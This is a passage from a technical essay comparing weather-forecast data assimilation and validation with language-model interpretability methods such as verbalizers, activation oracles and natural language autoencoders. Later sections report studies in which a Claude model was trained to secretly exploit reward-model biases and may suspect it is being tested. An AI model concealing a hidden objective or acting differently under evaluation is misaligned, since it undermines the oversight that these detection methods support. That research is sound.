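The main example was cloud. Stations on the ground report what fraction of the sky is cloudy, infrared sensors record the low temperature of cloud tops, and cameras on satellites record reflected sunlight. The decoders for these three instruments predicted clouds in matching places. The station decoder produced detailed cloud patterns over the South Pacific, where stations rarely report cloud, so it could not have just memorized the typical cloud cover at its stations. The visible-light decoder predicted clouds in regions that had been dark throughout the input window, so the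 information must have come from other sensors. However, the station forecasts contained some odd patches over the western United States and North Africa, possibly artifacts of individual stations.

Another test changed the viewing angle, an input that describes the instrument rather than the weather. A satellite that scans from side to side looks through more air at the edges of its track than directly below, and in one ATMS channel this changes the reading by about 10 K. GraphDOP reproduced the effect well. When Lean and colleagues set the angle to zero everywhere, the effect vanished from the predictions and the underlying air masses became visible. Training had never supplied a zero angle at the edge of a track, so GraphDOP must at least partly separate the effect of the angle from that of the weather. They leave open whether it models the physics or just subtracts an average correction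 for each angle.

In the most informative experiment, Lean and colleagues trained a separate version whose only input was infrared data from a weather camera on the Meteosat satellites, which see one side of the Earth. Its training targets still included observations from the whole globe. Inside the satellites' view, the network correctly located a deep low south of Iceland and estimated its pressure well, although the camera does not measure pressure. It also found the jet stream, a band of strong wind high in the atmosphere. This is the same kind of correction as in the two-variable example at the start, where measuring one variable improved the estimate of another.

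Outside the satellites' view, the network predicted smooth maps close to the seasonal average. The deep lows of the North Pacific were missing, and the errors were about as large as those of a long-term average. The network still did better than the long-term average only in a strip between about 70 and 100 degrees east, downwind of the observed region.

In forecasters' terms, the network returned its prior where it had no observations. This is a warning for anyone who decodes hidden quantities from a network, because a decoder gives an estimate for every location without indicating whether observations or the training average determined it. The team could tell in this experiment because they knew which half of the globe the satellites covered and had ECMWF's analysis for comparison.

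Lean and colleagues also examined the state only through its decoders. A more direct study would examine the latent values themselves. A 2026 conference abstract in the APS meetings archive describes doing this for GraphCast, the network that Slivinski and colleagues tested, by using sparse autoencoders on its intermediate layers to find distinct features. FSOI could also be calculated at the latent state by replacing the observations with the latent values under xᵃ and xᵇ. That would show which latent points and features accounted for the improvement in a forecast, though nobody seems to have tried it on GraphDOP.

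### Comparisons with the adjoints of physical models

Sensitivities that look plausible to a meteorologist may still be wrong in detail. A stricter check compares them with those from the adjoint of a physical model. In *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024) compared sensitivities from GraphCast and the hybrid NeuralGCM with those from MPAS-A, a conventional model with a hand-written adjoint.

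GraphCast's derivatives passed the tangent linear test, and the two sides of the adjoint test agreed to 15 digits, so the derivatives were correct for GraphCast. The team then changed the west–east wind at one point in the core of a jet stream and used the linear models to carry the change forward six hours. In MPAS-A, the disturbance moved downstream. In GraphCast, part of it moved downstream, but a strong response remained at the original point and extended above and below it.

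The backward calculation had similar faults. Tian and colleagues computed how the temperature at one point depended on conditions six hours earlier. In MPAS-A's adjoint, it depended on a wave-like pattern of temperatures upstream. In GraphCast's, it depended on temperature only at the point itself. GraphCast's sensitivity to wind was noisy, and its sensitivity to humidity was about ten times MPAS-A's. NeuralGCM did better, with recognizable patterns upstream, but it also had noise at various heights, which the team attributes to the model's learned parts.

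The humidity comparison is the least certain of these results, because MPAS-A's adjoint leaves out processes in which moisture is very important, such as convection and radiation. These omissions could account for some of the difference in humidity, but they can't explain a wind disturbance that stays in place in a jet stream.

In a 4D-Var system built on GraphCast, such errors would make the correction from a single observation noisy, with structure far from the place of measurement. Tian and colleagues warn that this could improve the fit to that observation while making the state worse elsewhere. Slivinski and colleagues found a related problem in an ensemble filter, where GraphCast's surface pressure lost its correlation with the upper air.

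Other comparisons have had better results. Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, studied Xynthia, a destructive storm that struck western Europe in February 2010. They used the network SFNO and the adjoint of a physical model to calculate how the energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay depended on the atmosphere 36 hours earlier. In both calculations, the main influence was the same narrow band of moist air. According to CW3E's summary of the study (2025), the two models also responded similarly when the team changed the starting state by realistic amounts.

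In *Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity*, Doyle and Lloveras (2026) report correlations of 0.7 or more between the sensitivities from networks and those from physical adjoints in over 100 cases. They also computed five-day sensitivities with GraphCast for Storm Pedro, which hit Spain and France in February 2026. The sensitive regions tilted upstream with height, as they do in physical adjoints.

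The choice of forecast quantity may partly explain the disagreement with Tian's results. Tian and colleagues traced the temperature at a single point, while the other two teams used a total or an average over a region. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so if the gradients for 100 points have unrelated noise, averaging shrinks that noise tenfold and leaves any shared pattern intact. A network could then give useful sensitivities for a whole storm but poor ones for a single grid point. Nobody has tested this explanation on the same network and the same day. A correlation of 0.7 also leaves about half the variance unexplained.

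The training method may cause some of the errors. In slides for the same ECMWF workshop as Boucher's, Penny argues that networks like GraphCast have a "dead" Jacobian, meaning that their derivative matrix suppresses growing disturbances. Training for the lowest average error rewards a network for predicting the mean of all likely outcomes, and small disturbances that grow chaotically mostly cancel in that mean. The claim may be too strong for GraphCast, because Doyle and Lloveras found small changes to its starting state that grew quickly over five days. But they searched for the most effective changes, and typical ones might still grow too slowly.

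### Four networks and one exact reference

When a network's sensitivities disagree with those of a separate physical model, the cause is unclear, because the two also differ in resolution, variables and included processes. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, avoided this problem by simulating a thin two-dimensional layer of fluid heated from below, in which warm plumes rose and cold ones sank. The same equations supplied the training data and the adjoint, so any disagreement with the adjoint had to come from the network.

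They trained four kinds of network on 50 simulated runs, using the same loss function and training schedule for each, and tested them on 20 more. All four gave stable forecasts. Even after 100 steps, the average error stayed below about 12% of the size of the true fields, and for the best network it stayed below 6%.

The team then calculated how the average temperature of a small region at step 20 depended on the temperature and motion of the fluid at earlier times. They compared each network's sensitivity, g, with the adjoint's, g*, using cosine similarity and relative error. Cosine similarity, g·g*/(|g||g*|), is 1 if the patterns match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. Relative error, |g − g*|/|g*|, also reflects differences in size.

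| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Cosine similarity to the adjoint | Relative error of sensitivities |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | 0.3 | about 2 |
| AFNO | 3 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| FNO | 4 | 0.3 | about 2 |

Three of the four networks estimated sensitivities with a relative error above 1, which is the error of an estimate that is zero everywhere. The Swin Transformer was the second-best forecaster, but its sensitivities were no more accurate than those of the worst forecaster. The adjoint showed a continuous band of sensitivity leading back along the path of a plume, while the Swin Transformer showed broken patches of mixed sign.

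A network can forecast well with the wrong derivatives. Suppose the next value of some quantity is x₁ + ½x₂, and that x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the training data. A network that computes 2x₁ − ½x₂ then makes perfect forecasts on such data, because both formulas give 1.5x₁. But its derivative with respect to x₂ has the wrong sign. If a forecaster used this network in 4D-Var, with uncorrelated background errors in the two variables, a later reading higher than the forecast would lower the estimate of x₂ instead of raising it. Real training data are less extreme, but weather and fluids also vary much more in some directions than in others, and forecast errors are a poor check on derivatives in directions where the data hardly vary.

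Chen and colleagues suggest that each network's design affects how accurate its sensitivities are, and that the Swin Transformer, for example, fragments its derivatives by dividing the map into windows. They call this a hypothesis because the networks may also differ in size and in how well training worked. The good result for IFactFormer-RB does show that ordinary training on forecast error can produce fairly accurate sensitivities.

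### Different attribution methods answer different questions

A derivative is one way to express how an output depends on an input. *Attribution* methods instead divide an output among the inputs. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches on Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three variables whose equations give exact reference answers.

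The function x² has a derivative of 6 at x = 3, which describes the effect of a small change in x. Multiplying the derivative by the input gives 18. Integrated gradients gives the difference between the outputs at x = 3 and at a chosen baseline, which is 9 for a baseline of 0 and 5 for a baseline of 2. All four values are correct, but a reader who mistook one for another would be badly misled.

Higgs and colleagues trained a small network to predict the Lorenz system a quarter of a time unit ahead, with an error of less than 1%. They applied seven methods from three families: plain derivatives, derivatives multiplied by the input, and methods with a chosen baseline. For each family, they built a reference by putting the derivatives of the true equations into the same formulas. In the second and third families, which are attribution methods, the sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99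 with the family's own reference, except for one method that discards negative contributions. Correlations with the other attribution family's reference were only 0.19 to 0.33.

By this classification, FSOI is a baseline method. It explains the difference between two forecast errors, using the forecast from the background as its baseline. This baseline is more natural than zero or a long-term average because the forecaster considered it likely just before the observations arrived.

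The study's second finding supports Chen's. The Lorenz system has two calm regions, where small errors hardly grow, and an unstable corridor between them. The network's forecasts were somewhat better in the calm regions, but its derivatives there agreed less well with the true ones. Training corrects wrong derivatives where errors grow quickly, because they make the forecasts visibly bad, but many wrong derivatives give equally good forecasts where errors stay small. The scoring method may add to the contrast, because a derivative matrix is easier to match when it has one dominant direction. Even so, low forecast error in a region is poor evidence that the network's sensitivities there are right.

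### Describing the network or describing the world

In another test, Chen and colleagues changed the starting state by various amounts, ran each of their four networks forward, and compared its response with the one its gradient predicted. The two agreed closely for every network, but the same changes in the real equations gave different responses. So although the Swin Transformer's gradients accurately described how the network responds to changes, they poorly described how the fluid does.

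A researcher who wants to know why the Swin Transformer made a certain forecast needs its actual gradient, including the unphysical patches, because smoothing them away would hide how the network works. A forecaster deciding where to send an aircraft for extra measurements needs the sensitivities of the atmosphere. Doyle and Lloveras propose using GraphCast for this purpose, so their comparison with physical adjoints is essential.

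The same distinction matters when searching for better starting states. *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025) describes using GraphCast's gradients to find the starting state that best reproduces the weather that followed. Higgs and colleagues cite a study in which corrections found this way cut GraphCast's ten-day errors by 86%, and they take this as a sign that such gradients can reveal biases in the ERA5 reanalysis. But a correction can also work by cancelling GraphCast's own errors. If a model's forecasts are always half a degree too cold, starting it half a degree too warm improves the forecast but makes the starting state less accurate. A better forecast alone therefore doesn't show whether the correction fixed an error in ERA5 or offset one in GraphCast.

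Often no trusted adjoint exists. Chen and colleagues had none for a network that predicts El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, so they used three indirect checks. The sensitivities were similar across 11 past events, predicted the network's response to realistic changes, and matched known precursors such as weakening trade winds. The first check would miss an error that recurs in every event. The second concerns only the network, and all four fluid networks passed a version of it. Only the third involves the real ocean, and it can confirm known precursors but gives little support to a new one.

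A researcher studying a language model usually wants to explain the network itself, so the model's own gradients are the right ones to use, within the limits that perturbation tests reveal. Chen's results suggest that two models can give nearly the same outputs and still depend on their inputs in different ways. An investigator in case (b) who relies on a substitute model therefore could not assume that its gradients carry over to the original. Researchers could test this by training one open model to imitate another and comparing their gradients on the same text.

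## Validation against independent observations

When a corrected starting state improves a forecast, the correction may have brought the state closer to the truth, or it may only have offset an error in the model. To tell which happened, forecasters need measurements that were not used in the correction. A close fit to the measurements they did use is weak evidence that the state is accurate, because they can make that fit as close as they like.

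### The cost of fitting too closely

In the first worked example, the background had an error variance of 4 and the instrument had one of 1, so the best gain was 0.8. With that gain, the analysis differs from the reading by a fifth of the innovation, and the squared difference averages 0.2. The analysis has an error variance of 0.8. Raising the gain to 1 makes the analysis equal the reading, but it makes the estimate worse, because the analysis then contains all of the instrument's error and its error variance rises to 1.

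A forecaster can estimate the error variance of the analysis using a second instrument whose readings are kept out of it. Suppose this instrument measures the same quantity as the first, also with an error variance of 1, and its errors are unrelated to those in the analysis. The squared difference between its readings and the analysis then averages 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 with a gain of 0.8, and 1 + 1 = 2 with a gain of 1. Subtracting the second instrument's error variance from this average gives the error variance of the analysis.

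*A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation* (2007) distinguishes data assimilation from model validation. Assimilation assumes that the model is imperfect and builds on knowledge from earlier cycles, so its success does not independently test the model.

Forecasters often score a forecast against the analysis for the same moment, because the analysis has a value at every grid point. If the forecast was also the background for that analysis, the two share errors and differ only by the correction that the observations made. For a directly measured quantity and the best gain, K, this difference has a variance of K × B, where B is the forecast's real error variance. If B is 4 and the gain is 0.8, the forecast appears to have an error variance of 3.2. If poor instruments reduce the gain to 0.1, the apparent error variance falls to 0.4. Where there are no observations, the analysis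 equals the forecast, so the forecast appears to have no error.

*On methods for assessment of the influence and impact of observations* (2023) warns that errors in a forecast of a few hours are unlikely to be independent of errors in the analysis used to check it, and compares alternatives to that analysis as a reference. Using an analysis from a separate run of the same system reduces this dependence but takes extra computing time. Observations don't depend on the forecast, but they can have larger random and systematic errors than an analysis, and errors in the observation operator also affect the score. In a simulation the truth is known exactly, but forecasters first have to check that the simulated atmosphere resembles the real one.

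### Withholding observations and removing instruments

In *cross-validation*, forecasters withhold some observations, make the analysis from the rest, and compare the analysis with the withheld ones. They can repeat this with different groups until they have withheld every station. Fan and colleagues' comparison with ERA5, which found a temperature gap of 0.09 K, used a single withheld group. Cross-validation shows little about the regions between stations if each withheld station has an assimilated neighbour a few kilometres away.

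In an *observing system experiment*, forecasters run the system twice over the same weeks or months, once with every observation and once without a whole type of instrument, and compare the forecasts. In a 2019 experiment without any aircraft reports, ECMWF's short-range forecasts of wind and temperature at flight altitude were up to 15% worse, and forecasts were significantly worse for up to seven days. ECMWF publicized this result when airlines cancelled most of their flights in March 2020.

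Forecasters need to score both runs against the same reference. If they scored each run against its own analyses, the run with fewer observations would have an unfair advantage, because its analyses stay closer to its forecasts.

The result also depends on which instruments remain. Suppose two instruments measure the same quantity, each with an error variance of 1, and the background variance is 4. With both, the analysis has an error variance of 0.44. Removing either one raises it to 0.8, but removing both raises it to 4. Someone who removed only one instrument at a time would greatly underestimate what they contribute together.

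### Anchors and the cost-function check

Many satellite instruments have biases, which forecasters estimate along with the atmosphere's state. These bias estimates can be wrong if the model is biased too. Suppose the model is 1 degree too warm and every instrument has an adjustable correction. The system can then add 1 degree to every reading, so that the instruments and the model agree on the wrong temperature.

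To prevent this, forecasters use *anchor observations*, which they trust to be nearly unbiased and assimilate without a correction. High-quality balloon measurements and radio occultation can both serve this purpose. Radio occultation measures how the atmosphere bends signals between satellites, and it relies on precise timing instead of a calibrated radiation sensor. Once forecasters have assimilated an anchor, however, it is no longer an independent check on that analysis.

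Another check requires no additional data. At its minimum, the cost function J satisfies

2J = dᵀ(HBHᵀ + R)⁻¹d

where d is the list of innovations. If the errors have zero mean and the assumed covariances are correct, this averages exactly the number of observations. In the example with one instrument, an innovation of 3 gives 3²/5 = 1.8. Squared innovations average 5 in the long run, so 2J averages 1, for one observation. If the forecaster had assumed half the true variances, it would average 2.

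The check is very sensitive when there are many observations. With a million observations and Gaussian errors, chance typically changes the total by about 0.14%, so a single analysis can show that the covariances are too small overall. But the check tests only the combination HBHᵀ + R. Like the innovation variance, it can't separate B from R or detect a wrong correlation with an unmeasured variable. An underestimated error variance for one instrument can also cancel an overestimated one for another.

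### When withheld data are not independent

A withheld observation is a fair test only if its errors are uncorrelated with those of the analysis. Suppose the two instruments in the cross-validation example are of the same make and their errors have a covariance of 0.5. With a gain of 0.8, the squared difference between the analysis and the withheld readings averages 1.8 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. Subtracting the instrument's variance of 1 gives an estimated analysis error variance of zero, but the true value is still 0.8. A gain of 1 gives the same estimate, so the check can no longer show which gain is better.

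A shared bias has a similar effect. If both instruments read 0.5 too high, the analysis is 0.4 too high, but it differs from the withheld readings by only 0.1 on average.

The background can also contain information from the withheld source. A station that always reads high may have influenced yesterday's analysis, and through it today's background, even if forecasters withhold today's reading. The problem is harder to see with a learned weather model. ERA5, a common training set, is itself an analysis that assimilated many of the stations a network's developers might later use for testing. If they test on a later year, the network can't have memorized the test readings, but a station's constant bias may still be in both the training data and the test data.

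### A starting state that improves the forecast

The corrected starting states cut GraphCast's ten-day errors by 86%, but they cut the average error of a different network, Pangu-Weather, by at most 21%, on day 4. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) investigated this difference.

If a starting state has been warmed above the true temperature only to offset a cold bias in GraphCast, a model without that bias will produce forecasts that are too warm when it starts from that state. A correction that brings the state closer to the truth should improve both models' forecasts.

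Vonich and Hakim first kept the starting state fixed and adjusted GraphCast's weights. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two much thinner matrices to each weight matrix, so training adjusts few numbers. For each of 36 dates in 2017, they fitted these additions to the following ten days of ERA5 weather. Adjusting about 90,000 numbers, equivalent to roughly 0.25% of the network's parameters, reduced the error at day 10 by 86%. Adjusting the starting state had reduced it by about as much.

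They then adjusted the weights and the starting state together and varied the penalty on each correction. The average improvement in the height of the 500-hectopascal surface stayed between 74% and 80%, whether nearly all of the correction was in the weights or in the starting state. It is therefore impossible to tell from the forecasts which of them was wrong. The same ambiguity arose in the weak-constraint 4D-Var example, where one observation raised the estimates of the starting error and the model error equally.

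To separate them, Vonich and Hakim accepted a change to the starting state at each step of the search only if it improved the ten-day forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. If a change helped only GraphCast, they rejected it and changed GraphCast's weights instead. The table shows the average reduction in 500-hectopascal height errors over ten days.

| Correction | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
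|---|---|---|
| Starting state, without the referee | 79% | 14% |
| Starting state, with the referee | 31% | 21% |
| Starting state and weights, with the referee | 75% | not applicable |

Most of GraphCast's original improvement did not carry over to Pangu-Weather, which suggests that much of the fitted correction offset GraphCast's own errors. With the referee, the starting state helped the two networks by more similar amounts, and changes to the weights recovered most of the remaining improvement.

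However, the weight changes are not a general repair of GraphCast, and seem to work mainly with the starting state they were fitted to. With the unmodified ERA5 starting state, they improved the forecast by 7% on day 1 but made it 9% worse on day 5. When Vonich and Hakim allowed a separate set of weight changes for each forecast day, the overall forecast loss fell by 87%, compared with 76% for a single set. They can't tell how much of this is real correction and how much is fitting to one stretch of weather, and they are now less sure that their earlier 30-day results show that the atmosphere is predictable for that long.

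Whether the starting state selected using Pangu-Weather is closer to the truth remains open. Pangu-Weather was no longer an independent check once the search used it to select changes, because those changes were chosen to improve the same score reported in the table. A third network would be a fairer test of the 21% figure. Both networks were also trained on ERA5 and scored against it, so the evaluation could miss an error common to all three. Vonich and Hakim write that agreement between models cannot prove that an analysis is more accurate, and that proof would require independent observations and additional models.

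### Recorded activations as an exact check

An investigator in case (b), who sees only a network's outputs, has an advantage over forecasters if they can test a copy of the network. They can run the copy on other prompts, record the true activations, and estimate those activations from the outputs alone. The recordings have no measurement error (R is zero), so the difference between estimate and recording is exactly the estimate's error.

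The test prompts must be independent of the data that trained the estimator. Activations at neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so the investigator should assign each document entirely to either training or testing. The test prompts should also resemble the prompts of interest, since a method that works on short questions may fail on a long hidden instruction.

Cosine similarity can overstate how well an estimate matches the true activation, because activations often share a large common component. For example, if the true activation is (10, 1) and the estimate is (10, −1), their cosine similarity is 0.98. But if the average activation is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

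*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) uses a centred score for a related task, in which a network receives an activation and writes a passage intended to reproduce that activation. On 400 activations from passages withheld from training, the centred cosine similarity was 0.80 for a single attempt and 0.87 for the best of 64. A similarity of 0.87 still leaves about a quarter of the target's squared length unexplained. Choosing the best attempt also requires the target activation, which an investigator with only the outputs doesn't have.

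### Checks when nothing measures meaning

In case (d), researchers know the activations but not what they mean, and no instrument can measure their meaning. Researchers can still test an interpretation by intervening, for example with activation patching, and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the interpretation predicts. They can test a method by planting a fact or behaviour in a model and checking whether the method finds it. They can also apply the method where there is nothing to find and check whether it reports a finding anyway.

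John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed the *control task* for probes in 2019. The researcher gives each word a random label, trains the same kind of probe to predict the labels, and compares its accuracy with that on the real task. If a probe identifies nouns and verbs with 97% accuracy but also reaches 92% on random labels, it can evidently memorize words, and its high score shows little about how the network represents grammar. The 97% would be more informative if the probe reached only 60% on random labels.

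Sparse autoencoders need similar controls. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial activations built from components they had chosen. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions. They trained four types of autoencoder and counted a direction as recovered if a dictionary entry closely matched it.

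A dictionary can reconstruct the data well even when most of its directions are wrong. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 directions, and one of them found only 3. The fourth type, TopK, which strictly limits the number of active entries, found 99.9%. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

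Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with random baselines on real activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, where the true components are unknown. One baseline kept the dictionary's directions at their random starting values. Another fixed the encoder, which determines when an entry becomes active. A third, called "soft-frozen", let each direction change but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting value at 0.8 or more. The soft-frozen baseline scored close to fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), detecting concepts with single entries (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

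The soft-frozen version is a weaker control than it sounds, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 to something it has learned. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The fully frozen versions performed less well, explaining 58–60% of the variance, compared with 85% for a trained autoencoder, and scoring about 0.6 on editing facts. But in one comparison, fixing the directions completely made no difference to concept detection, and both versions scored 0.70. With more than 70,000 entries, some will match a given concept by chance.

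Researchers can also train sparse autoencoders on a language model with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues, which found that the resulting entries were about as interpretable as those from trained models. An entry can therefore have a recognizable theme because of patterns in the text, even if the model has learned nothing.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method itself. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests the evaluations directly by scoring 35 autoencoders trained on artificial data, along with deliberately damaged copies and a perfect autoencoder built from the true components. A benchmark that can't distinguish the damaged copies from the perfect autoencoder is no use for comparing the rest.

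### Do descriptions go beyond the text?

Several recent methods train a language model, called a *verbalizer*, to describe another model's activations in words. The descriptions are easy to read, but they can be correct without reflecting anything about how the other model processes its input. The verbalizer might reconstruct the input text from the activations and base its answer on that text, which critics call *text inversion*, or it might rely on what it learned in its own training.

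Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two such methods on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. A trained verbalizer that received activations from Llama 3.1 answered 64% correctly, as did the same language model when given the original text and no activations. The other method, Patchscopes, answered 38% correctly. When the language model was instead given text that a separate network had reconstructed from the activations, it still matched the trained verbalizer on most question types.

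Li and colleagues then trained a model on biographies of imaginary people with invented foods, sports and countries, so that the verbalizers could not have learned the facts elsewhere. Given the model's activations from questions about those people, the trained verbalizer and Patchscopes both scored zero on all six attributes. The researchers then taught the invented facts only to the verbalizers. Depending on the attribute, the trained verbalizer gave the invented answers 12–45% of the time and Patchscopes 24–50%, although the model they were describing had never learned them. With at most ten possible answers per attribute, guessing could explain the trained verbalizer's lowest score but not its highest.

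In a larger version of the test, a simple probe also identified only 18–38% of the attributes, so the activations may not have represented the facts clearly. This could partly explain the verbalizers' zeros.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, responded with broader training and their own planted facts. They trained an activation oracle, a verbalizer that answers questions, on about a million examples, none of them from specially modified models, and then tested it on such models. On a version of the imaginary-people test, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to 14% for the open models, and reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. In another test, on models that had learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Text inversion can't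 explain these successes, because the facts and the words were never in the input. However, most of the oracle's answers were still wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues note that it answers even when it has little basis for an answer.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested the published oracles on new tasks. They gave the language model Qwen3-32B mathematical problems, some with a necessary fact missing, and found 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that appeared in its reasoning in both situations, so that only the earlier context differed. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified the missing fact. They also tested whether it could detect when a user's stated preference had influenced an answer. It scored 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe scored 0.77, but they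 tested it on its own training data, which inflates its score.

The reply, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026), whose authors include Karvonen and Nanda, reports that the oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On a task about flattering the user, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance, but its relative preference for "Yes" over "No" separated the two kinds of case with a score of 0.83. This doesn't explain the critics' 0.60, which was already a score of that kind, though from a different test. It might help explain the 53 identical answers, because a small change in the oracle's preference would not change its answer. Comparing the preferences directly would settle whether it does.

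Bauer and colleagues also argue that critics gave the oracles too few activations. When asked why a model was about to reconsider its reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last token's activation. With activations from the last 50 tokens it scored 2.10, higher than the language model scored when given the full text. They improved the training data too, but say that oracles still often invent details. Repeated sampling helps identify reliable answers. When they kept only the secret words on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94% were correct, compared with 47% of all answers, but only 19% of cases met this threshold.

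### Descriptions trained by reconstruction

Unlike activation oracles, a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) doesn't need training questions with known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) pair a verbalizer, which describes an activation in words, with a second network that turns the description back into an activation. They train the two networks together to reproduce the original activation. For three Claude models, the reconstructions explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

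That score alone can't validate the descriptions, for the reasons given at the start of this section. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discuss how a useless description could score well by containing a hidden code or copying the input. To test for a code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning. Descriptions sometimes quoted the input, but the team argues that complete copying is impossible because descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and the training inputs were longer.

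*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a stronger test against copying. It applies a base model's verbalizer, without further training, to models that were trained from that base model to hint at different secret words. When three of these models received exactly the same text, the verbalizer gave three different answers. The text and the verbalizer's own knowledge were the same each time, so neither can explain the differences.

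Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay's writer. The model received either the text or natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions of four to eight of its own activations from that text. It was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text under almost all of 32 wordings of the question. Mossing also worked on the original method.

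The descriptions therefore revealed information that this model could not report from the text. That information was still in the text, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better from the text alone. The verbalizer may also have worked out some answers that the activations did not represent.

Interventions test whether a description concerns something the model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a rhyme that would normally end in "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the description of the model's activation to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another test, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave more odd numbers. The edit didn't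 mention odd numbers or any particular answer, so it did more than make the model likelier to say a word from the edited description.

The researchers also tested the NLA on a model with a planted objective. This version of Claude Haiku 3.5 had learned from invented documents that the systems that score AI answers share 52 biases, and was then trained to exploit 47 of them secretly. The NLA's training data contained none of those documents, yet another AI system could use the NLA to find the cause of the model's behaviour. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the modified model, so its weights may already have contained information about the biases, which is the confusion that Li and colleagues demonstrated. Giving the verbalizer activations from an unmodified model would show how much of the answer came from its own weights.

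The evidence is less direct for beliefs that nobody has planted. NLA descriptions suggest that Claude sometimes suspects it is being tested without mentioning it. Such descriptions became less common when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, and they rose or fell as expected when the activations were pushed towards or away from this suspicion. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that these results show some internal state that tracks the difference between tests and real use. This is weaker than concluding that the descriptions state the model's belief correctly.

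Individual statements in the descriptions are often false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked statements about the input and found general themes more reliable than names or quotations, and repeated statements more reliable than isolated ones. In their Claude models, the rate of false statements hardly changed during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that unsupported details increased in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. Lek, Xia and colleagues reduced the increase by rewarding descriptions for distinguishing between distributions of possible activations instead of reproducing a single activation.

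Bazzani and Mossing found that training can also make descriptions less useful even as reconstruction improves. All their test scores rose during the first 100 of 500 training rounds. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and the methods the model used to solve math problems. They suggest that details that help reconstruction may displace those an investigator needs.

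A short final stage of training, which rewarded true statements about the text and penalized false ones, made such statements considerably more accurate. But a judge can check only statements about the text, so the improvement may not extend to statements about the model's reasoning. Testing whether it does would require planted facts or behaviours that were not used in that training.

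## Monitoring systems while they run

Tests on withheld stations or planted facts show how well a method works on the cases chosen for them. A forecasting centre must also notice problems in daily use, such as a satellite sensor that starts to drift. Many centres therefore monitor the differences between observations and forecasts, called innovations, as Laloyaux and colleagues mention. This takes little extra computation because the analysis needs the innovations anyway. Several AI companies now monitor language models with similarly little extra computation, by reading activations that the model already computes.

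### Testing one innovation

Whether an innovation is suspiciously large depends on the size of the errors that the forecaster expects. For a list of innovations d with expected covariance S = HBHᵀ + R, the *normalized innovation* statistic is

dᵀS⁻¹d

If the errors are Gaussian and S is correct, the statistic for a single measurement exceeds 3.84 in 5% of normal cases. In the first worked example, d is 3 and S is 5, so the statistic is 9/5 = 1.8, which is below this threshold. The reading would have to differ from the forecast by about 4.4 to reach it. The cost-function check in the previous section applies the same expression to all the observations at once to test B and R, whereas here the forecaster assumes B and R are correct and tests the reading.

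Suppose two instruments measure the same quantity, each with an error variance of 1. The background error, with its variance of 4, affects both innovations, so S has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). The 5% threshold for two measurements is 5.99. If both innovations are 3, the statistic is only 2. If one is 3 and the other −3, it is 18, although each reading would pass the test on its own. A background error moves both innovations in the same direction, so opposite innovations suggest that an instrument is faulty. If both innovations are 7, the statistic is 10.9, and the forecast is more likely to be wrong because the instruments agree.

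### When a check rejects good data

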